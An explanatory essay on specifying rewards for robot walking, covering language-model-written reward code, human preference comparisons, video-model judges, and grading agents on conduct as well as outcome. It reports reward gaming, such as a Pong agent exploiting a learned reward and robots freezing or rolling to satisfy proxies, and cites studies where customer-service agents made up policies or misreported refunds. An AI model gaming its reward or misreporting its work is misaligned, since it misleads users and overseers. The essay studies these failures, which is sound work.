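Here v is the robot's horizontal velocity and v\* is its target velocity, both in metres per second. If v\* is 1, a robot that matches it gets 1 point per step, one moving at half that speed gets 0.37, and one standing still gets 0.02, even if it has frozen in a good mid-stride pose.

The margin shrinks at low target speeds. If v\* is 0.3, standing still earns 0.70, and a modest penalty for effort could make it the best policy again.

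The formula also doesn't specify how the robot should move, so trotting, bounding and dragging itself along on its belly all earn the same reward at the same speed. The full reward therefore includes terms for torque, joint power, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action, vertical movement and body height. These discourage some ugly or wasteful ways of moving, but none describes a gait, and someone has to choose a weight for each term.

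*Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2020) adds a reward term for moving the feet in the direction of travel, so a foot is rewarded while it swings forward but not while it is on the ground. The researchers found that this made learning faster and more robust. But over a whole stride, each foot travels as far as the body does, whether the robot steps or slides. If the term is proportional to speed, a robot that slid with its legs locked would get as much reward from it as one that walked the same distance.

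### Language models that write the reward

Someone still has to turn the word "walk" into terms like these. In 2023, several groups had language models do this by writing the reward as code.

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) first had GPT-4 describe the motion by filling in a template with blanks for quantities such as body height and speed. GPT-4 then turned this description into settings for ready-made reward terms, each of which penalises the squared difference between a measured quantity and its target. A planner works out the robot's actions as the robot moves, so the user sees the result immediately and can ask for changes.

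For a gait, the template has blanks for how often each foot steps, how high and how far it swings, what share of the time it spends in the air, and how its timing compares with that of the other feet. If a foot is in the air half the time, its target height at time t is

h(t) = max(a sin(2πbt + c), 0)

where a is the height of the step, b is the number of steps per second and c shifts the timing. No fixed pose can match a target that keeps moving. With a step height of 10 centimetres, a foot that stays on the ground has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5 centimetres. The best fixed height, about 3 centimetres, still has an error of 3.9.

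The weights determine which mistakes matter most. By default, the squared error in forward speed has a weight of 0.1, and the squared error in each foot's height has a weight of 2. If the target speed is 1 metre per second, marching on the spot incurs a penalty of 0.1 per time step. Sliding at the target speed without lifting any of the four feet incurs an average penalty of about 0.02 (4 × 2 × 0.05²). These settings penalise marching on the spot five times as much as sliding, although the word "walk" doesn't imply that preference.

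The system solved 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for one that could only combine ready-made skills. The nine tasks for the four-legged robot included sitting, rolling over, lifting a paw and spinning, but not ordinary walking. The evidence on gaits comes from a demonstration in which the robot learned to moonwalk on its hind legs. This took four instructions, the last of which was to travel backwards while swinging its feet as if moving forwards. In code, that only requires giving two numbers opposite signs.

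Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, let GPT-4 write the formulas as well. Its reward for a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg, has four parts:

- It pays for the turning speed of the foot joint, in either direction.
- It subtracts 100 if the top of the robot is below 1.25 metres or if either of two other leg joints has a negative angle.
- It subtracts 50 if the robot's horizontal speed or the foot joint's turning speed is below 0.1.
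- It pays for forward speed, and penalises backward speed ten times as heavily.

Nothing in the reward code requires the robot to turn over, and only the last part distinguishes forwards from backwards. A robot that hopped along while waggling its foot could collect the reward. Yet Xie and colleagues judged that the trained robot did a backflip in all 100 test runs. The robot's mechanics or the course of training probably contributed to that success rate, so it is weak evidence that the code specifies a backflip.

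*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) added a search over reward functions. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards, and the program trains a policy on each and picks the best policy using a separate task metric. GPT-4 then revises that policy's reward using a record of how the reward's parts changed during training. Five rounds and five fresh starts produce 400 candidates for each environment. The final rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks.

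The search still depended on people to define success, because they supplied the task metric. In one experiment, a person instead commented on how a humanoid ran, asking for a safer, more stable run, and GPT-4 revised the reward to match. Most of 20 outside users preferred the resulting gait to the one from the original search, even though the new gait was slower.

Eureka also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen, which is a continuing behaviour. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then practised the sequence of orientations that made up the spin. When trained on either stage alone, it couldn't complete a single cycle. A sequence of target poses can therefore specify a continuing motion.

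### Adding a pose score or a video judge

Code can get all its numbers right and still produce unnatural movement. Cui, Liu and colleagues, in *GROVE* (2025), tried to prevent this by adding an image-text score:

R = ω₁R_pose + ω₂R_code

OpenAI's o1-preview writes R_code. R_pose is the CLIP similarity between the sentence and the robot's pose. A small network, trained on 1.7 million frames of realistically rendered human poses, predicts the pose's embedding directly from the joint angles, which saves rendering a picture at every step. The joint angles don't include velocities, so R_pose is still a single-frame reward, and only R_code can reward movement.

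R_pose also serves as a check on the code. If R_pose falls for eight steps in a row and ends below 0.1, the language model writes a new reward. This check can catch code that leads to the wrong pose, but a humanoid frozen in a good mid-stride pose would pass.

Thirty people rated the humanoid's motions from 0 to 10 on five instructions, including "walking like a model" and "position body in a shape of 'C'".

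| Reward | Task completion | Naturalness | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose score only | 6.79 | 5.95 | 16 minutes |
| Code only | 6.65 | 6.18 | 19 minutes |
| Both | 7.92 | 6.79 | 7 minutes |

The two rewards work better together, but these averages include both poses and movements, so they don't show whether the code helped more with movement. The humanoid also used a controller that had already learned to move from recordings of people. The language model's prompt specified that other mechanisms handled stability and locomotion.

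Robots that learned from scratch are a better test. A four-legged robot scored 8.90 for running forwards, and another scored 8.41 for walking sideways. A humanoid scored 6.28 for bowing, compared with 3.48 using improved textures and the CLIP reward from Rocamonde and colleagues. The robots are too different for their bowing and running scores to be compared, but the combined reward clearly worked without a target pose.

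Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models*, used a video judge to revise the code. Their method, MoVLR, controls a simulated human body with 700 muscles and repeats four steps:

1. A planner finds movements that score well under the current reward, which takes five or six minutes.
2. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash compares a video of the result with the best video so far and picks the better one.
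3. Gemini describes what is wrong with the winning movement and suggests changes to the reward.
4. A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder, edits the code.

A full run of 15 rounds takes up to two hours. On rough ground, the early rewards emphasised height, speed and balance, and later ones gave more weight to details such as foot placement and step symmetry.

The instruction was to walk at about 1 metre per second with good posture. With the rewards developed for each terrain, the body covered 2.76 metres on rough ground and 2.25 metres on a slope in ten seconds, only about a quarter of the requested speed. Soedarmadji and colleagues conclude that MoVLR outperforms human-written rewards, but on the project's web page they also describe its performance as slightly lower than the human baseline.

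The most relevant comparison is with a version of the loop that gave the judge four evenly spaced stills instead of the video. With the full video, the body walked further on flat, rough and sloping ground. If the clips lasted ten seconds, the stills were two or three seconds apart, too far to show how one step led to the next. But the video also led to smaller errors when the body had to turn a bottle or a cube to a target position, so its advantage wasn't specific to gaits.

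### Sensors and thresholds

This reward code needs the robot's speed, joint angles and surroundings as numbers. A simulator provides them, but a real robot has to measure or estimate them. When Yu and colleagues moved their system to a real robot arm, they located objects with an image detector and depth measurements. Xie and colleagues also used an image model and a depth camera. A code-based reward can therefore still depend on a vision model, although locating a cube is a narrower task than judging how a robot walks.

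Someone also has to decide where one behaviour ends and another begins. Suppose a robot steps with two feet, half a cycle apart. If each foot is in the air for 40% of the cycle, both are on the ground for 20% of it, which makes the gait a walk. If each is in the air for 60%, both are in the air for 20%, which makes it a run. The boundary is at 50%, and a program can check it exactly with contact sensors. A definition based on speed would put the boundary elsewhere, so a slow jog could count as running under one definition and walking under the other.

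A language model can fill in these numbers, but a person has to notice if they are wrong. In the moonwalk demonstration, the user saw the mistake because the result appeared immediately. In MoVLR, people chose the target speed and put it in the instruction.

### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught Hopper to do backflips without writing a reward for them. A rater watched pairs of clips about 1.5 seconds long and chose the clip closer to a backflip. The rater could also call a tie or answer "can't tell", and the program discarded the "can't tell" pairs.

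The robot needed about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to learn to flip, land upright and flip again. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it had about 70 hours of simulated experience by then. The clips add up to about 45 minutes, so the rater saw only around 1% of that experience. The researchers rated the backflip themselves and knew exactly what they wanted, though contractors did the rating for most of the standard tasks.

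Three processes ran at the same time. The robot practised, using a neural network's predictions as its reward. The program selected pairs of clips for the rater, favouring those on which several versions of the network disagreed most. The networks kept learning from the rater's answers.

To learn from a choice, the program needs to connect rewards with preferences. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which is closely related to the Elo ratings in chess. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted rewards of the two clips. The probability that the rater prefers the first is

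P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 2, P is about 0.73. Training minimises −log of the probability that the network assigned to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the first clip and 1.31 if the rater picks the second, so an unexpected answer leads to a larger correction. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71.

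MVR learns from ViCLIP's scores with a similar formula, and *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) still uses this one for human choices.

The formula depends only on the difference between R₁ and R₂. The rater can choose between two failed attempts, such as one that tips backwards and one that falls forwards, without defining a finished backflip or scoring either clip. A backflip ends in the pose it started from, but the rater can see the turn in between. Raters also don't need a goal state to compare two attempts at walking.

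But although the rater judges whole clips, the network scores each time step separately and adds up the results. The total doesn't depend on the order of the steps. This still works for a backflip because the robot's observations include velocities, so the network can reward turning backwards. OpenAI's researchers also wrote a backflip reward by hand, which relies on the same quantity:

r = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × drive + 0.05 × backslide)

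Here "backroll" is the backward turning speed, "drive" measures how hard the joints push in the direction they are moving, and "backslide" is the backward speed. Standing still earns nothing, and turning forwards normally loses points. OpenAI describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". This reward function took two hours to write and produced a less elegant flip than the comparisons did.

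If the observations had been single images, the network could not have rewarded velocity. For video games, Christiano and colleagues gave it four frames at a time. They also mention that a network with memory could score a whole sequence, which would remove the limit on order.

In the reported test on simulated robots, comparing single time steps worked much worse than comparing clips. The answers came from a program that had access to the true reward, including any speed terms, rather than from people. Single steps did worse because each answer contained less information, not because the program lacked information about movement. The result therefore doesn't show how well a person could judge walking from stills.

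The raters' instructions also limited what the agent could learn from the comparisons. For a two-legged walker, contractors had to prefer whichever robot moved further to the right and use height to break near-ties. They were judging speed by eye and had no instruction to prefer a natural gait. The researchers removed the usual penalties for large torques because raters can't see torque. Comparisons can therefore leave energy use as unconstrained as a simple speed reward does.

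The judge also has to keep judging new behaviour as the robot learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the learned reward covered only part of the task, and agents sometimes exploited what it left out. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

### Vision-language models as judges

It is reasonable to spend an hour of a person's time on a backflip, but not on every sentence a user might type. MoVLR shows how a vision-language model could replace the person. Gemini receives two videos and the instruction, and outputs "first" or "second". The prompt includes no measurements, so Gemini has to estimate the speed from the videos.

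Gemini's answers aren't always consistent, so Soedarmadji and colleagues ask it for several assessments. They also argue that bad revisions are usually rejected later because they don't improve performance, but Gemini also decides whether performance has improved. If it consistently prefers a stiff shuffle to a natural walk, further rounds will preserve the mistake.

Other evidence suggests this is a real risk. In the exercise tests by Monte e Freitas and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro barely beat guessing when it compared two videos. Asking it repeatedly and taking the majority answer would hardly help. If errors were independent, a judge that is right 52% of the time would need about 1,700 votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time, while one that is right 80% of the time would need seven. But a model that misreads a video will probably misread it again, so even 1,700 votes might not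 be enough.

Those videos differed subtly, in how well people performed an exercise. It should be much easier to tell a robot that walks from one that falls over. A model judge may therefore be most useful early in training and become less reliable as the robot improves and the differences get smaller.

None of these results separates order, direction and speed, and the two attempts at an exercise can differ in all three as well as in posture. The scores in *RoboReward* measure progress on manipulation tasks, so they don't separate these factors for gaits either. The closest evidence on direction is InternVideo2's trouble with forward and backward flips, but that model gives similarity scores instead of answering questions.

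A designer could test a judge on each ability before using it. Starting from a clip of a robot walking forwards, the program could make three altered versions:

- **Direction:** the same clip played backwards.
- **Order:** the same frames in a random order.
- **Speed:** the same clip at half speed, with an instruction that gives the original speed.

The judge would see each altered version beside the original and choose the one that fits the instruction. This needs no human labels, because the program records which clip it altered. With 100 pairs, a judge that was only guessing would get 59 or more right less than 5% of the time. The shuffled clips might be too easy, since a judge could identify them by their jerky movement, but a judge that failed even that test could be ruled out.

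### Does the difficulty disappear?

If a program can measure speed and a rater can recognise a backflip, continuing behaviour may not be inherently harder to score than a pose. The results from Xie and colleagues support this. They tested the rewards that GPT-4 wrote on six tasks, with 100 runs each:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | Moving forward | 100% |
| Hopper | Front flip | 99% |
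| Hopper | Backflip | 100% |
| Ant (four legs) | Moving forward | 94% |
| Ant | Lying down | 98% |
| Ant | Waving a leg | 95% |

The robots did about as well on the other tasks as on lying down, the only pose task. The researchers judged the runs themselves, and "moving forward" is less demanding than walking well. Even so, these results show no gap like the large one between standing and walking under single-frame rewards. Much of that gap can disappear once a reward can use velocities.

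For example, a reward for waving a leg can increase with the speed of that leg's joints, in either direction, and penalise movement elsewhere. Each joint has a limited range, so the robot has to keep swinging the leg back and forth to keep getting the reward. This works without specifying any pose within the wave. But the reward doesn't specify how wide the wave should be, so a rapid tremble could score as well as a friendly wave.

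Code can also make a pose harder to specify. The instruction "lie down" left unclear which way up the four-legged robot should be, and a user had to correct it after watching the result. A target picture would have shown the correct orientation before training began, just as a speed reading shows whether a robot in mid-stride is moving.

Some qualities remain difficult to score because people can recognise them but can't easily put them into numbers. Yu and colleagues give "walk gracefully" as an example and suggest letting the user show the robot a video. The video would provide a target motion, but the program would still have to work out which parts of the motion make it graceful.

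## What this implies for specifying intended behaviour

A score can enforce only the distinctions that appear in the scoring model's input. If two behaviours produce the same input, they get the same score, however good the model is. For example, a video of someone walking gracefully contains the gracefulness, even if a program can't detect it, but a still image doesn't.

The problem that can make a robot freeze in mid-stride also affects many everyday instructions. The final image can look the same whether or not the robot obeyed "carry the box gently", "knock before you go in" or "never touch the wall". Enforcing these instructions requires some record of what happened along the way.

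The record of past behaviour can be small, as with the reward for trotting, which needed only one bit of memory. Sometimes the surroundings still show what happened earlier, which is the best argument for checking only the end state. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks for a simulated humanoid, with a success rule for each. When the robot pours water from a kettle through a coffee dripper, at least 150 ml must go through and at most 5% may spill. A check at the end can catch a spill because the spilled water is still there.

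The final state of a scene may not show what a robot did. Brushing against a wall usually leaves no mark, and a toy piano looks the same before and after a melody, so the piano task needs a log of key presses. Even with a complete record, someone has to decide which parts of it matter. The piano task requires the last presses to match the melody, so a robot can apparently hit several wrong keys first and still pass.

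### Grading the result and the conduct

Studies of software agents can show how much a check on the result can miss. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) studied three language models as customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. The agents talked to simulated customers and used tools to look up and change records. The benchmark, τ-bench, counts a task as a success based on its outcome, such as whether the database ends up in the right state.

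Cao and colleagues then had GPT-5 read each full transcript alongside the company's rules. A success still counted only if the agent passed six checks. It had to follow the rules, describe them correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer their questions.

| Agent | Shop: result only | Shop: result and conduct | Airline: result only | Airline: result and conduct |
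|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. In the shop, Mistral ranked above Kimi when only results counted, but below it when conduct counted too.

The judge seems accurate enough for differences this large. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen assessments and at least 93% of the flagged airline successes for each model. But these checks mostly measure false alarms, so the judge may have missed other violations. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts.

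These models date from 2025, but the gap remains in newer ones. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, found 650 runs across 16 systems in which the agent's reply passed but the run failed a stricter evaluation.

The content of the record also matters, because a log of database changes alone would not show many of the airline violations. Only 24% to 35% of them were actions that broke the rules. Most of the others involved what the agent told the customer, such as a made-up policy or a wrong refund.

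The agent's own account isn't a safe substitute for a log. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on tasks in which a tool returned an ambiguous reply whether or not the operation had worked. In 235 of the 310 episodes where this happened, the agent neither successfully checked the outcome nor successfully retried. Agents completed 14 of 180 tasks when the operation had failed, compared with 67 of 180 when it had worked.

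One could still object that grading conduct isn't worth the effort, and some evidence supports this. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for known software bugs. A useful test fails while the bug is present and passes once developers fix it. The agents could run their tests on the faulty code but never saw the fix.

The researchers asked whether a model's rating of the agent's work helped predict which tests were useful, beyond what they already knew from how each test behaved on the faulty code and what it cost to produce. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen useful test ranks above a randomly chosen useless one. Across 1,255 attempts, ratings from four smaller judges did not clearly change the AUC. The largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, raised it by 0.05. Once the prediction also used eight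 simple counts, such as how many files the agent read, that judge added only 0.02, which could be chance.

This is a good reason not to use a judge when conduct matters only as evidence of the result. It doesn't apply to rules that matter in themselves. If an agent opened a file it was supposed to leave alone, a correct result doesn't undo that. The reason also doesn't apply to walking, where there is no separate result to predict.

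Yan and colleagues found that telling the largest judge the result of running the test on the faulty code raised the AUC of its ratings by 0.10. A judge that knows the result bases its grade partly on it, so a designer who wants conduct graded separately should probably withhold the result from the judge.

The comparison between customer service and walking breaks down in several places:

- Rebooking a flight has an end state, and the rules are additional to it. Walking has no end state, so a check on the result has nothing to look at.
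- Software can log every action exactly. *GroundEval*, for example, *GroundEval* (2026) checks access control from recorded actions with fixed rules and no model judge. Movement is continuous, so someone has to choose thresholds.
- The company's rules are in writing. Cao and colleagues say their method can't cover unwritten professional norms, and most of what makes a walk look natural is unwritten.
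- Cao and colleagues tested finished agents and didn't train them on the outcome check. Their numbers show how often the check misses violations, not how often training on it would cause them. Freezing, by contrast, can be the best policy under a single-frame reward.

### End states as stand-ins

A designer can avoid scoring a gait by replacing "walk" with "get ten metres away". The new goal is a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies what the designer wants. People who have moved ten metres have usually walked, but a humanoid can also crawl, hop or roll that distance.

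The reward may even favour one way of moving over another. Suppose the robot gets one point on arrival, and walking takes 10 seconds while rolling takes 8. With time steps of 0.015 seconds, rolling arrives about 133 time steps sooner. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the return from rolling is about 3.8 times as high.

A weak learner might still walk because it happened to find walking first. A more capable one is more likely to discover rolling, so a proxy that worked in early tests can fail as training improves. The designer could require the robot's torso to stay a metre off the ground, but checking that requires a record of the whole journey, and hopping would still pass.

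The experiments by Yan and colleagues show how loose a reasonable proxy can be. A test that catches a bug must fail on the faulty code, and 722 of the agents' tests did. Only 208 of those met the full definition of a useful test, which also required that the result be repeatable and that the test still fail after an unrelated change. Most of the rest failed for a reason the fix didn't address.

Careful designers add conditions to close such gaps. In the Artificial Analysis tasks, a box has to rest on the shelf with the robot's hands away from it, so a robot that is still holding the box in place does not pass.

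In many cases, though, the person only cares about the end state, so leaving the method open is an advantage. A designer who wants the car in MountainCar to reach the flag doesn't need to prescribe how it rocks back and forth. To check whether specifying the end state is enough, a designer can imagine the strangest way of reaching it and ask whether that would be acceptable. Hopping may be acceptable for delivering a parcel that doesn't break, but not for demonstrating how to walk after an injury.

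### Why is the robot standing still?

The same video of a robot standing still when told to walk can result from a reward the designer specified badly, a scoring model that misreads its input, or training that missed a better policy.

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) describes the Optimization Verification test, a simple way to separate faults in the reward from faults in training. In its example, a helicopter learning to land with its engine off does worse than a human pilot. The designer calculates the reward for the pilot's flight and for the learner's. If the pilot's flight scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm is at fault. If it doesn't, the reward is at fault. The test works even if the pilot's flight is imperfect, as long as it is better than the learner's.

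For the humanoid, the designer needs a recording of the same robot walking well from the same starting position. The program scores it with the exact reward used in training, including the camera, the discount and any penalties, and compares its return with that of the frozen policy. In an episode of 100 steps with γ = 0.95, a constant reward of 1 returns about 19.9. With invented average scores, there are two possible results:

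- **The reward is at fault:** walking averages 0.27 and freezing 0.29, so their returns are about 5.4 and 5.8. More training would only make the robot better at freezing.
- **Training is at fault:** walking averages 0.29 and freezing 0.26, so their returns are about 5.8 and 5.2. A better policy exists, and the learning algorithm didn't find it.

If the reward is at fault, the designer still needs to know whether to change the scoring model or its input. A person can take the model's place, see exactly the same input, and give 1 point if it fits "a person walking" and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model was scoring clips that covered a full stride. Ignoring the first moments of the episode, the returns might be:

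| Scorer | Input | Walking | Frozen in mid-stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Clips | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Person | The same clips | 19.9 | 0 |
| Person | Single frames | 19.9 | 19.9 |

The person can easily tell the clips apart, so the clips contain enough information and the error came from the model. A better model might fix it. When shown only single frames, even the person gives both robots full marks, so the fault is in the specification and the designer has to change the input.

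The test is more informative when applied to many failures. Suppose robots froze on 20 different prompts, and in 19 cases freezing scored at least as high as a good recording. Better training could then fix at most one of those failures.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the reward is right. If walking returns 5.8, freezing 5.2 and hopping on the spot 6.1, the designer would conclude from the test that training is at fault, but better training would produce a robot that hops. The designer has to repeat the test whenever the robot learns something new. A recording can also score badly for irrelevant reasons, such as a different body or camera, so it's safer to use several recordings.

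Sometimes the simulator is at fault. Lecture slides by Ng on the same helicopter problem list it as a possible cause of failure, alongside the reward and the learning algorithm. If a humanoid with round feet can't stand on one leg, for example, there will be no recording of that pose to score.

The main drawback is that the test needs an example of the behaviour, which the sentence was supposed to make unnecessary. A designer who has a good recording could train the robot to imitate it instead. The test is therefore most useful for checking a scoring model on a few familiar behaviours before relying on it for others. Walking is a convenient choice because a hand-written reward can produce the recording, though a model that passes on walking could still fail on another behaviour, such as juggling.

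### What a short sentence leaves open

"A person walking" doesn't specify a speed, direction or style. The robot has to move in some particular way, so something else determines these details. A language model may fill in a target speed, a video generator may produce a typical walk, or the learning algorithm may converge on whichever gait is easiest to learn.

Rocamonde and colleagues similarly warn that the reward will be wrong if the text contains too little information about what the person intends, or if the model generalises poorly from it. They expect this risk to grow as tasks become more complex, and suggest that a model could discuss the task with the user before producing a reward.

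They also call independent monitoring "crucial" for agents trained on automated feedback. Independence matters because if a robot has found a pose that CLIP wrongly accepts, a monitor that uses CLIP will probably accept it too. A speed sensor or a person watching the robot wouldn't have the same error. Rocamonde and colleagues left open how reliable such rewards remain when an agent is heavily optimised against them.

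Mazzaglia and colleagues emphasise GenRL's preview of the target because a user who sees the wrong motion, such as a slow shuffle, can reword the prompt at once. With most earlier methods, the user has to train an agent to find out which behaviour the prompt rewards. The preview can fail on complex scenes, and it shows only what the agent will try to do, which may differ from what it learns to do.

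Sikchi and colleagues present imitation as a guard against gaming. RLZero's shortcut gives up part of that protection, and even perfect imitation would reproduce a bad video. But people can check the intermediate video, and in at least one experiment it also improved the result. When the researchers skipped it and mapped the sentence directly to a policy, the share of comparisons won against the baseline on the two-legged walker fell from 91.4% to 65.7%.

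People leave these details open too. Someone who says "walk over here" rarely gives a speed, and a model trained on human videos can learn what people usually mean. Relying on this probably works well for ordinary requests, and asking about every detail would be tiresome. It works less well in unusual situations, such as walking beside someone on crutches. The user also may not realise that the system has made a choice until the robot moves.

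### Would better models solve this?

Rocamonde and colleagues expect more capable models to fix many but not all of the failures they saw with CLIP. Better models should make fewer mistakes about what a picture shows, and they could ask sensible questions about an incomplete instruction. But they still couldn't recover a distinction missing from their input.

A stronger version of the reply is that robots may no longer need these rewards. In the Artificial Analysis tests, language models controlled the simulated humanoid from a short instruction. They had five practice episodes per task, then were tested in ten new scenes with the notes and code they had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package, but none got any laundry into the washing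 machine.

Current models can therefore walk to a goal on instruction, with no image-text score to exploit. But the gait may come from a separate, pretrained controller. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, and did better when they supervised such a controller. If one supplies the gait here, whoever trained it had to specify walking.

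Someone still has to decide what counts as success. Artificial Analysis needed a separate rule for each task, and most of the rules describe an end state, such as a box on a shelf or a chessboard showing checkmate. Under the box rule, a robot that staggers to the shelf does as well as one that walks there smoothly.
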